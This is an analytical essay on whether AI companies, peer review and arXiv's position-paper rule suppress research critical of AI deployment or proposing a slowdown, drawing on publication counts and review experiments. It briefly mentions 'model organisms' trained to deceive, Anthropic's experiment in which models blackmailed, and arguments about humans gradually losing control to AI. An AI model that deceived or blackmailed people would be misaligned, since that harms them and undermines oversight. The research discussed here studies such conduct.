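The number of reported cases doesn't show how often companies suppress research, and nobody outside Google knows the rate there. Reuters found three papers that Google had tried to make less negative. Dean said at the time that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. If all three were among 200 such papers, the rate would be 1.5%. But Reuters could only count the cases it heard about. If each case had a one-in-twenty chance of reaching a reporter, there would have been about 60, and the rate would be 30%.

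Whether a blocked paper gets publicity also depends on what it says. In an invented example, a company's staff write 100 critical papers and 900 others in a year, and the company blocks 10% of each. If researchers complain to a newspaper about two of the ten blocked critical papers and one of the 90 others, most of the resulting stories will be about suppressed criticism, even though the company showed no bias. A biased company could also appear fair if its critics were too frightened to speak or had learned not to start critical projects.

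The findings that companies chose to publish have the same limitation, because we don't know how many similar findings they withheld. An outside assessor with access to a company's approval records could compare the published findings with the withheld ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four projects in November, none of which covers decisions about what staff may publish.

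## How much is published on AI systems in use

Outsiders can't see companies' approval records, but they can compare what companies publish with what universities publish. A university researcher doesn't need an AI company's permission to submit a paper. If company reviewers block a lot of research on the risks of AI products, that research should make up a much smaller share of company papers than of university papers.

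*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). It reported that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Both shares are low, and the gap between them is smaller than we would expect if companies were suppressing such research.

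### How Strauss and colleagues counted papers

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers by researchers at the 11 institutions from January 2020 to March 2025 that had terms like "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards, the documents companies release with a new model, even though companies often discuss a product's risks there. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

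To find the safety and reliability papers, the researchers first kept only papers that used a word like "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "trust", which roughly halved the set. A language model then read the remaining titles and abstracts, rejected about two-thirds of the papers, and sorted the other 1,178 into eight categories. The paper gives three different names for the model (o3-mini, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini) and doesn't report that people checked its labels, so the category counts are approximate.

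Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors. A company with two of a paper's four authors, for example, got credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

Companies put a larger share of their published work into safety than universities did, at 15% compared with 12%. Calculating these shares requires care because the "All Generative AI" row in the paper's table leaves out the 1,178 safety papers. Before the adjustment, the row lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, or 8,261 in total. Adding the companies' 383 safety papers brings their total to 2,540, which gives the 15% share. Dividing 383 by 2,157 instead gives an incorrect share of 18%. We can infer little from these shares about which safety topics companies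 or universities chose.

### What the 4% and 6% measure

The headline figures, 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers, come from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers and are adjusted for authorship. They are shares of generative AI research, not of safety research. Based on the proportion of each topic's papers that counted as safety work, an estimated 16% of the safety papers covered these areas, but this is rough because a paper can match more than one topic.

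The percentages of output below are calculated from the adjusted counts.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university output | Share of company output | Papers in the area that are safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 55% |
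| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 94% |

Most of the gap comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Strauss and colleagues write that universities published three to five times as many papers as companies on medicine and misinformation, but their table shows about six times as many, compared with 2.3 times as many papers overall. Companies published relatively more than universities on accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, and fixing these gives a company a better product to sell. Companies and universities devoted nearly the same share of their papers to flattery, persuasion and auditing, where a company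 might have more to hide, but companies published only six or seven papers in each area, so one or two more would change the result.

The keywords are crude. A paper counts as medical if it mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. The title of the chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues wouldn't match because it uses the term "medical assistants", but a paper on using a language model to summarise hospital notes would match even if it never considered harm. Only about a quarter of the medical papers were safety work. The 4% and 6% are best read as a measure of how often researchers write about these areas, and the share of papers that would count against releasing a product could be quite different.

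### Why company suppression probably isn't the main cause

If companies had covered these areas at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers instead of 67. Even if company reviewers had blocked all 26 of the missing papers, that would explain only a small part of the shortage. Universities have no such reviewers, and they also devoted 94% of their papers to other things, so something else must be keeping the numbers low in both places.

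This comparison has several weaknesses. Companies can see how people use their products, so one might expect them to publish much more on the subject than universities do. If so, a similar share could hide a large shortfall. Some university researchers also take company money, which blurs the line between the two groups. And the papers are counted by topic, not by conclusion. A company might approve a paper on reducing hallucinations and stop one arguing that hallucinations make its product unfit for hospitals, and its share of papers on accuracy would still look normal. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that company approval doesn't explain most of the scarcity, but weak evidence that companies treat critical papers fairly.

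Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and testing, while universities came to do most of the research on ethics and bias. This shift may reflect commercial pressure. Strauss and colleagues think it does, though they also blame an intellectual tradition of focusing more on future catastrophes than on present products. Companies published little on policy or the effects of released products throughout the period, so those gaps aren't new.

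Google DeepMind's total output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which fits reports of tighter publication rules there. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, which DeepMind's rules can't explain.

Paper counts probably understate the companies' influence, because the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. If researchers elsewhere choose topics based on what companies study, they can end up neglecting the same topics.

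### Access to usage data

A likely shared cause is that outsiders can't see what happens after a company releases a system. The company has records of conversations, errors and safety incidents, while university researchers mostly have press reports, databases of known incidents and a few collections of old chats. Studying whether a chatbot makes people more dependent on it over a year requires either the company's records or volunteers who take part for a year. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their collection on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families had already sued over both.

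Companies' own research also has gaps. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying Claude use without exposing private conversations, covered users of Anthropic's app but left out businesses that build their own products on Claude.

Strauss and colleagues work for the AI Disclosures Project, which gives them a reason to favour this explanation, and their paper counts can't test it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing it. It examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on seven subjects including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of content moderators. If access matters, outsiders should do well on subjects they can study by prompting a model and badly on subjects that need internal records.

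That is roughly what Reuel and colleagues found. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did, but only developers could give authoritative figures on where training data came from, what a model cost, or how they treated moderators. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped win customers or meet a legal requirement. So outsiders lack the data because the companies that hold it have little reason to share it.

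The firms that use AI also reveal little. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risks. A company can study a risk without mentioning it in public, so this count doesn't measure how much research companies do. It does suggest that researchers would learn only part of what happens when a bank or an insurer uses a model if they relied on records from OpenAI or Google.

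Without access to company records, some studies are impossible and others are more expensive. Bean and colleagues recruited volunteers instead, but because the scenarios were invented, they couldn't observe what real patients do over months. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share records in tiers, with limited samples for approved academics and more for auditors who sign confidentiality agreements. They also propose some legal protection for companies, because the records could be used against them in court.

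None of this explains a shortage of slowdown research. Nobody needs chat logs to draft a treaty.

### Newer figures from conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) covers many more papers, 69,290 in all, from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Silva wanted to find out whether safety research deals with racism against Black people, and found that it almost never does. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race. Silva also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used, which is directly relevant to how much is published on systems in use.

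Only 0.8% of the safety papers, or about 17 in six years, drew on deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of the 4,226 ethics papers, or about 200. Only 1.1% of the safety papers studied people, and 94% relied on automated measurements. Automated tests are cheap and can be run without anyone's cooperation, which makes them attractive to both university and company researchers.

Part of the difference between the two fields comes from how Silva defined them. Silva classed harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics, and used safety to mean mainly the misuse or loss of control of very capable models. Researchers can study discrimination in a hiring tool that employers already use, but they can't collect field data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The figures also exclude journals, and so leave out the chatbot trial in *Nature Medicine*. Medical journals may publish a good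 deal of research questioning deployment that isn't included in counts of AI conference papers.

Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. If these trends continue and neither field changes its methods, research on deployed systems will be a shrinking share of the combined safety and ethics literature, even as the number of papers grows.

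### Companies' incentives and a forecast from 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Research on training models with human feedback made up 39% of the papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up 24%, and robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unusual inputs, made up 13%.

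One analysis considered three incentives for companies to research each safety topic: reputation, regulation, and making their products more useful. All three favor training with human feedback, since it makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or break the law, and much better at following instructions. The incentives are weak for research on "model organisms", which are simple systems deliberately trained to misbehave, for example by deceiving, so that researchers can test safety methods on them, much as biologists use mice. Such work may frighten customers and give regulators evidence. It can also create a legal risk, because a court may find a company negligent if it knew that its product could be unsafe. A company's research questioning deployment carries the same legal risk.

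Delaney and colleagues found one paper on model organisms. They predicted that companies would remain reluctant to do this work, except for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered it.

The limited evidence since then is consistent with them so far. Anthropic has kept publishing work on model organisms. A list of its posts, which a reader shared in the comments on Lennart Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety*, includes an open-source copy of a model organism for practising audits. A language model compiled that list, so it needs checking. Anthropic's blackmail experiment doesn't count, because Anthropic hadn't trained the models to misbehave. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 13 safety outputs from OpenAI and 14 from Google DeepMind, but these counts don't show how many involved model organisms. The forecast would be wrong if either company had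 published several that did in 2025 and 2026.

Silva found only three conference papers on model organisms in six years, which also seems to support the forecast, but conference figures would leave out anything a company posted only on its website. Finke classified posts and papers from the three companies' websites and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic, but a reader pointed out that he had probably missed the company's separate alignment blog.

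Delaney and colleagues left out research on governance and on systems already in use, so their map can't show that companies neglect slowdown research. Their total of 80 company papers would be the same however many papers the companies had published on how to run a pause.

### How to count papers on slowing AI

Silva's categories give a rough idea of how little slowdown research these conferences publish. Of the safety papers, 21 were mainly about policy and governance, and six were about strategy and forecasting. Even if all 27 were about slowing down, they would make up 1.2% of safety papers, well below the 5% of AI researchers who wanted much slower progress in 2023. But these conferences publish little governance research of any kind, so the figure reflects their focus more than attitudes to a pause. Some slowdown papers could also be among the 183 ethics papers on governance and law.

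Nobody seems to have published a count of papers on pausing or slowing AI. Counting them would be manageable, but searching titles for "pause" would miss most of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* has "Pause Button" in its subtitle, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) uses "halting". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has "moratorium" in its subtitle, and argues from game theory that countries would choose one out of self-interest if they thought losing control of AI would be harmful enough. Gan uses "restraint", and Scher and colleagues use "prevent the premature creation" of superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that covers a global halt, has no such word in its title. Searching for "pause", "halt" and "moratorium" would find only three of these six papers.

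A better search would cover abstracts and require both a term for advanced AI ("frontier AI", "superintelligence", "training run") and a term for slowing down:

| Search terms | Irrelevant papers they would also find |
|---|---|
| pause, halt, moratorium | pauses in speech; the halting problem in computer science |
| slow down, slowdown, decelerate | slow training or slow hardware |
| restraint, restrict, prohibit, ban, prevent | school bans on chatbots; limits on a robot's movement |
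| compute cap, training limit, red line | ordinary shortages of computing power |

Someone would then have to remove the irrelevant papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) did this on a larger scale. It used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. For slowdown research, people should check the model's choices, since a few mistakes would matter in such a small set. They should also record whether each paper favours a slowdown, opposes one or takes no side. Keywords can't show that, because supporters and opponents use the same words.

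The best comparison group would be papers on other AI policies, such as liability rules, licensing or export controls, from the same years and databases. Comparing slowdown papers with all AI papers would mostly measure the difference between policy research and engineering. Researchers could also check what share of the preprints in each group had reached a journal or conference after two years.

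Researchers could estimate how many papers a keyword search missed by comparing it with a search through reference lists. In an invented example, the keyword search finds 60 papers proposing a slowdown, the reference lists yield 40, and 30 appear in both. The keyword search found 30 of the 40 papers in the reference lists, which suggests that it catches about three-quarters of all such papers and that the true total is around 80. This works only if the two searches are independent. Both would miss a think-tank report that no database lists and nobody cites, so the real number would probably be higher.

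## Peer review, position papers and preprint servers

Counts of published papers leave out those that reviewers rejected. Machine learning publishes its main results at conferences, so conference reviewers matter most. ICML's main track received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552, or 27% (ICML, 2026). As with grant applications, most submissions are rejected whatever their topic.

### How a conference decides

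Organisers first remove papers that break the rules or don't suit the conference, which is called desk rejection. They send the rest to reviewers, usually at least three per paper, who write comments and give scores without knowing the authors' names. The authors respond, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions) recommends a decision to the people running the programme. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS allowed a week for discussion with the authors and another for discussion between the reviewers and area chair, and scheduled decisions for about six weeks later.

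ICML looks for area chairs with long reviewing experience and knowledge of several major areas of machine learning. They are well placed to judge a new training method but have no particular expertise in treaties.

A slowdown proposal also lacks most of what main-track reviewers look for, which is original research with novel results. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains no new algorithm and no score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods), and its conclusion is political. A machine learning reviewer could check whether 10^24 operations is a sensible limit for a training run, but could only guess whether China would admit inspectors. A reviewer who can judge only part of a paper may give it a low score in good faith.

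In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology. They counted 73 claims to have beaten the best previous benchmark result, either outright or under some restriction such as using little training data. Only three papers were about ethics. All 100 had been accepted, so the sample can't show whether reviewers rejected ethics papers or hardly received any. But Aitken and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers said that better benchmark scores were the only results reviewers accepted without further justification.

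### Is it scope, rigour or bias?

Conference organisers can reasonably reply to authors who complain of bias that a machine learning conference has no duty to publish treaty proposals, just as a heart surgery journal has no duty to publish papers on hospital budgets. Some slowdown papers are also weak. People who believe that a catastrophe is near may be tempted to emphasise the size of the danger instead of making an argument, and NeurIPS tells authors that urgency doesn't excuse a lack of rigour.

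The demand for rigour can be unfair if reviewers apply it unevenly. ICML asks that a position be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". No experiment could refute "governments should halt AI development" or "language model developers should report train-test overlap", yet ICML published a paper with the second title in 2025. A fair reviewer would look for falsifiable claims that the recommendation depends on, such as the claim that inspectors could detect a hidden data centre.

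Reviews would differ depending on whether papers were rejected for their scope, a lack of rigour or reviewer bias. If scope is the problem, papers on export controls or licensing should be rejected about as often as papers on a pause, and so should papers arguing for faster development. If rigour is the problem, reviewers should point to flaws that they would also penalise in a paper with the opposite conclusion. If bias is the problem, reviewers should judge the same methods more harshly when they dislike the conclusions.

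Some of the material for such a comparison is already public. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, posts its reviews online, including those for rejected papers. Researchers could collect the reviews of policy papers, remove anything that revealed a paper's conclusion, and ask independent readers whether each objection was fair. Finding enough papers that propose slowdowns would be difficult.

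Some reviewers are probably sympathetic to proposals for a slowdown. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of AI researchers wanted progress to be at least somewhat slower. If reviewers held the same views and conferences assigned them at random, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of a paper's three reviewers wanted slower progress, but only a 14% chance that at least one wanted much slower progress. A paper proposing a modest slowdown would therefore be much more likely to get a sympathetic reviewer than one calling for a halt, though reviewers can recommend papers they disagree with.

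### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

Even without any bias, conference decisions depend heavily on who reviews the paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which the 2014 NeurIPS chairs had two separate committees judge 170 of the 1,678 submissions. The chairs divided the reviewers between the committees at random, but assigned the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors had to answer two sets of reviews, and in return the conference accepted any paper that either committee chose.

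The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted. The sample was small, so NeurIPS ran a larger version in 2021, with about a tenth of that year's submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that 50.6% of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have raised the second figure to about 78%. The reviewers did much better than chance, but about half of the conference's papers would have been different with other reviewers.

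In 24 cases, one committee unanimously accepted a paper that the other unanimously rejected, so the disagreement between committees did not come only from borderline papers on which a committee was itself divided.

This randomness affects papers of every kind, so it isn't bias. But it makes a single rejection almost worthless as evidence of bias, even when the paper was good. It also gives authors a reason to try again. Suppose, as in the invented example near the start, that ordinary safety papers have a 25% chance of acceptance and slowdown papers 20%. If every author submits to four conferences and the decisions are independent, 68% of the ordinary papers and 59% of the slowdown papers eventually get in. Resubmitting therefore raises the slowdown papers' success rate from 80% of the ordinary rate to 86%. This hides some of the bias from anyone who counts published papers, but slowdown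 authors still lose more time.

### Experiments that changed only the result

Michael Mahoney tested reviewers for bias in *Publication Prejudices* (1977). He asked 75 reviewers for a psychology journal to judge manuscripts with the same experimental procedure but positive, negative, mixed or missing results. The reviewers were much harder on manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another. Each version had fewer than 20 reviewers on average, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

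Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues ran a larger test in medicine, *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010). They wrote two versions of an invented surgical trial, one in which a treatment worked better and one in which it made no difference. 210 of the 238 reviewers they assigned at two orthopaedic journals returned reviews.

| What reviewers did | Positive version | No-difference version |
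|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The methods sections were identical, but reviewers who saw the less welcome finding caught twice as many real mistakes. If the same thing happens to slowdown papers, every criticism in a biased review could be correct. The author couldn't prove bias by rebutting the review, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect it. The same difficulty applies to Google's complaint about missing references in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

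Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI papers, and the older results apply only loosely. Surgeons were presumably bored by a treatment with no benefit, whereas a machine learning reviewer may think that a pause would end their career. Mahoney's study is more relevant because his reviewers had a theory to defend, but it is almost 50 years old and covers only one small part of psychology.

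A conference could run the test fairly easily. Gan's model of when rival countries would keep to a pause would be a good basis, because small changes to its assumptions could make cooperation last or collapse. Half of the reviewers would get a version concluding that a pause would hold, and the other half would get one concluding that it would fail. To detect a drop in favourable reviews from 25% to 15%, the organisers would need about 250 reviews of each version. That is a lot of work to ask of volunteers for a fake paper, but few reviews for a conference with over 20,000 submissions.

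That design would miss a prejudice against the whole topic, since both versions are about a pause. To detect that prejudice, the organisers would need a third version that applied the same mathematics to an agreement on something else, such as export controls.

### Company influence at FAccT

Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022) that technology companies had too much influence at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. FAccT published "Stochastic Parrots" and should be one of the venues most receptive to research questioning deployment. According to Aitken and colleagues' summary of the study, corporate capture of the conference led to conflicts of interest in its peer review.

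That is a claim about who was in a position to affect decisions. Showing that a reviewer from a company had blocked a good paper would take different evidence. Aitken and colleagues note that it is very hard to tell capture from useful collaboration without proof of intent, which usually comes out in lawsuits, or some way of knowing what would have happened otherwise. FAccT did accept "Stochastic Parrots" when Google wanted it withdrawn.

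The study nevertheless identifies a weakness in the usual conflict-of-interest rules. Conferences normally stop people from reviewing papers by close colleagues or others at the same institution. But a binding pause would affect every frontier AI company, so a reviewer from any of them would have a stake in the argument even if they had never met the authors.

### Position paper tracks

The position paper track is the most important recent change for papers that argue instead of reporting results. ICML opened one in 2024, explaining that many important contributions didn't fit the format of a normal research paper. By 2026 its reviewers were supposed to judge whether a position was compelling and deserved more attention, whether or not they agreed with it. The call welcomed controversial topics and listed regulation among its examples. Authors have to state the position in the title, answer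 at least one serious opposing view, and say who should do what.

A slowdown proposal can meet all of these requirements without a new method or a benchmark. It may still lose points on one criterion, whether it will inspire constructive, civil discussion at the conference. One reviewer might think people should be arguing about a pause, while another might think the topic would only start a row.

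NeurIPS followed in 2025 with a position paper track that accepted few papers in its first year. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported 657 submissions, of which they and their fellow chairs desk-rejected 140, typically because the argument was hard to follow or the title didn't state it. They also turned away papers that mainly promoted the authors' own technical method. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and the track accepted 40. NeurIPS (2025) gives the acceptance rate as 8%, but the rate is 6% if desk rejections and withdrawals are counted.

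The chairs wanted a small number of papers to give each one more publicity, and they rejected some with high scores. They acknowledged complaints about a limited range of viewpoints and recommended a higher acceptance rate in future. The 2021 consistency experiment found that greater selectivity makes decisions more arbitrary, so a rejection here is even less informative than one from the main conference. About 35% of the reviewers also failed to respond properly, and the organisers had to find emergency replacements.

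Many of the people who complained that this track was biased thought it was biased against technical papers. NeurIPS (2026) conceded that the reviewers' expertise might have been lopsided and said it would recruit reviewers from the same pool as the other tracks. That could make it harder for papers proposing slowdowns to be accepted, since more of the reviewers will be technical specialists. However, the organisers gave "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" as an example of a topic they would welcome, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to exclude criticism of deployment.

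The track received 969 submissions in its second year. It required authors to write their papers themselves, and the chairs used detection software to look for AI-written text. NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejected 178 papers for breaking this rule and requested evidence of compliance for another 123. Almost a third of the submissions were therefore rejected or queried for a reason unrelated to their conclusions. A comparison of acceptance rates for slowdown papers and other papers would have to exclude these rejections.

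### arXiv's rule on position papers

Until recently, an author could skip peer review by posting a preprint. arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, changed its practice on 31 October 2025. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Decoder reported that authors must supply proof and that arXiv will probably refuse papers without it.

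arXiv attributed the rule to a flood of low-effort papers, many written with AI. 404 Media quotes it describing the worst as "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv also says the rule isn't really new, because it never officially accepted these kinds of papers and its moderators had let good ones in at their discretion. Researchers can still post ordinary research on the social effects of technology without peer review.

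The rule doesn't distinguish between papers for and against a slowdown, but it probably affects research that proposes slowdowns more than research that questions deployment. A trial of a medical chatbot reports new data, so its authors can post it as before, whereas much slowdown research consists of arguments and proposals. Economic models like Gan's should also be unaffected, which gives slowdown researchers an incentive to include equations even when their arguments don't need them.

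The rule also means that position papers authors would once have posted as preprints must again pass peer review. Acceptance by a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, generally isn't enough.

Delay may be the larger problem. Someone who finished a position paper in mid-May 2026 had just missed the NeurIPS deadline of 6 May. If ICML keeps to its usual calendar, its next submission deadline is in late January and the conference is in July. A proposal responding to a particular model or incident could be out of date by then.

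Authors can still post position papers that arXiv refuses on other preprint servers or personal websites. Stanford Libraries responded to the rule by noting that Stanford authors could put such papers in the university's repository and get a permanent identifier at once. Researchers who follow new papers through arXiv's listings won't see them there, however, so the rule affects readership more than whether a paper exists. It is too early to say how many position papers the rule has kept out, and no one can know how many were about slowing AI unless arXiv publishes its refusals by subject.

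### Journals, think tanks and forums

Law, policy and international relations journals are a better fit for a draft treaty. Their reviewers know how inspections and sanctions have worked in other agreements, and do not expect a benchmark. Student editors run most American law reviews, which accept very long articles and let authors submit to many reviews at once. International relations journals use expert reviewers and often take many months. But these reviewers may not be able to judge a claim about training runs or chips. Publishing in these journals can also do little for a computer scientist whose department mainly counts conference papers.

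Slowdown research is easy to make public. Think tanks can publish reports within weeks and send them straight to officials, though their checks vary from thorough outside review to a quick read by a colleague. Anyone can post on a forum such as LessWrong, where readers sometimes criticise a post in more detail than a conference reviewer would. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, published one of the best-known arguments for taking slowdowns seriously, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), online and without peer review. But an author whose paper is rejected by a conference can lose the credential, and with it some attention from other researchers and some help in getting the next job or grant.

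### What happened to some well-known papers

| Work | First public version | Peer-reviewed version |
|---|---|---|
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | October 2023 (preprint, under a slightly different title) | *Science*, May 2024 |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | January 2025 (preprint) | ICML position paper track, July 2025 |
| *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* | February 2025 (preprint) | ICML position paper track, July 2025 |
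| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* | February 2025 (preprint) | None known |
| MIRI's draft international agreement | November 2025 (preprint) | None known |

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in the policy section of *Science*, had 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It said that governments should be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt development if the systems showed worrying abilities, but it didn't demand an immediate pause. Its publication shows that a leading journal will print a proposal for a government-ordered halt, at least when the authors are very eminent and the halt is conditional.

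*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of society without any sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government. dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists the paper as a poster on its page *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) under a new, blunter title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper gives reasons someone might want a slowdown but doesn't design one.

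*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* was another poster that year. It argues against organising the field around human-level AI, and so asks researchers to change direction rather than stop. Two of its authors, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, also wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* with two colleagues at Hugging Face. That paper isn't among ICML's accepted position papers for 2025, and it seems to have remained a preprint. The four may never have submitted it, so its absence doesn't show that reviewers objected to its stronger demand.

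The draft agreement also seems to have remained a preprint, although an ICML workshop accepted Scher's follow-up on verification. The draft went online about two weeks after arXiv announced its rule, so the rule evidently hasn't excluded every paper that proposes a policy.

In this small group, the papers that describe a danger or criticise a goal appeared in a journal or at a conference, and the two that propose an outright ban on a type of AI did not. Reviewers' dislike of prohibitions could explain this, but so could a tendency for researchers who propose bans to write mainly for governments and not submit to conferences. Five papers are too few to show which explanation is right, and these five became famous partly because of where they appeared or who wrote them.

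More recent papers weaken the pattern a little. At ICML 2026, Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner and colleagues presented *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, whose title puts a condition on releasing a whole class of systems (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026). The position papers listed by ICML (2026) also include one by Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI researchers to lead work on arms control for military AI, including ways to verify agreements. In another, researchers tested a simulated committee of AI agents that chose patients for liver transplants, and found that it could disadvantage patients because of their sex, ethnicity or income. They argue that such systems need much stronger safeguards before hospitals use them.

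The same list includes a paper that, if right, would weaken the case for an urgent pause. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* disputes METR's finding of exponential growth and fits the same data with a curve whose steepest point has already passed. ICML evidently accepts arguments on both sides.

The conference has also given prizes to critical work. Its 2026 award for best position paper went to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, which warns that authorities could misuse methods for controlling what AI says. The runner-up argued that research on deepfakes neglects the victims of fake sexual images. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, the track's two chairs read all the nominated papers separately and ranked them almost identically. Both papers argue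 that their own field is causing or ignoring harm, but neither asks it to slow down, and the winner mainly criticizes safety research.

The easiest 2026 papers to find on pausing or pacing frontier AI as a whole are preprints, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Gan's paper and the two others from the autumn. The three autumn papers are too new for their lack of a peer-reviewed version to mean anything.

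One published example disproves the claim that no conference or journal will accept such work. Like a single grant, it can't disprove a bias, because outsiders don't know how many similar attempts failed. A lack of published examples can't prove a bias either. dblp lists 73 position papers at ICML 2025, and none of the titles calls for a pause, halt or moratorium. The closest are a few that urge researchers to stop pursuing ever larger models or AGI. If the share of papers calling for a slowdown had matched the 5% of AI researchers who wanted much slower progress, there would have been three or four. Reviewers may have rejected such papers, or nobody may have submitted any. ICML's organisers could find out by searching the submissions.

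## Whether few researchers choose the subject and few readers want it

If nobody submits papers calling for a pause, reviewers aren't to blame for their absence, though something else may have discouraged researchers from writing them. A researcher might decide against such a paper because they think a slowdown is unwise or impossible, expect the paper to change nothing, or fear it could damage their career. Only the fear of career damage supports the claim of bias, because the other reasons are judgments about the proposal or the paper's likely effect. The evidence about these decisions comes mostly from essays, surveys and the recollections of people who did publish.

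### Why safety researchers left the option unexamined

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace wrote that people worried about extinction from AI widely accepted that they shouldn't speed it up, but had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it down. She thought they were far less ambitious about politics than about engineering, because they would spend 15 years trying to design a godlike but perfectly good AI, yet reject coordinating large numbers of people as too grandiose.

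Her broad definition of slowing down included moving researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, and halting a type of work until developers could be confident it was safe. She conceded that people already studied some of this under other names, and that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community. She wrote three weeks after the release of ChatGPT and three months before the open letter asking for a six-month pause, so her essay helps explain why the subject started late but is much weaker evidence about 2026.

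Grace collected the reasons people gave her. Some concerned the merits, and funders give several of the same ones. Advanced AI might reduce other threats to human survival. Regulators can't write good rules for systems that don't exist yet. Safety research may be most useful just before a dangerous system arrives, so time gained earlier may be worth little. Other motives were less respectable. Some people hoped AI would arrive soon enough to lengthen their own lives, some disliked siding with Luddites, and some pictured sabotage or terrorism and stopped thinking about the subject. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo", but noted that the taboo would need explaining too.

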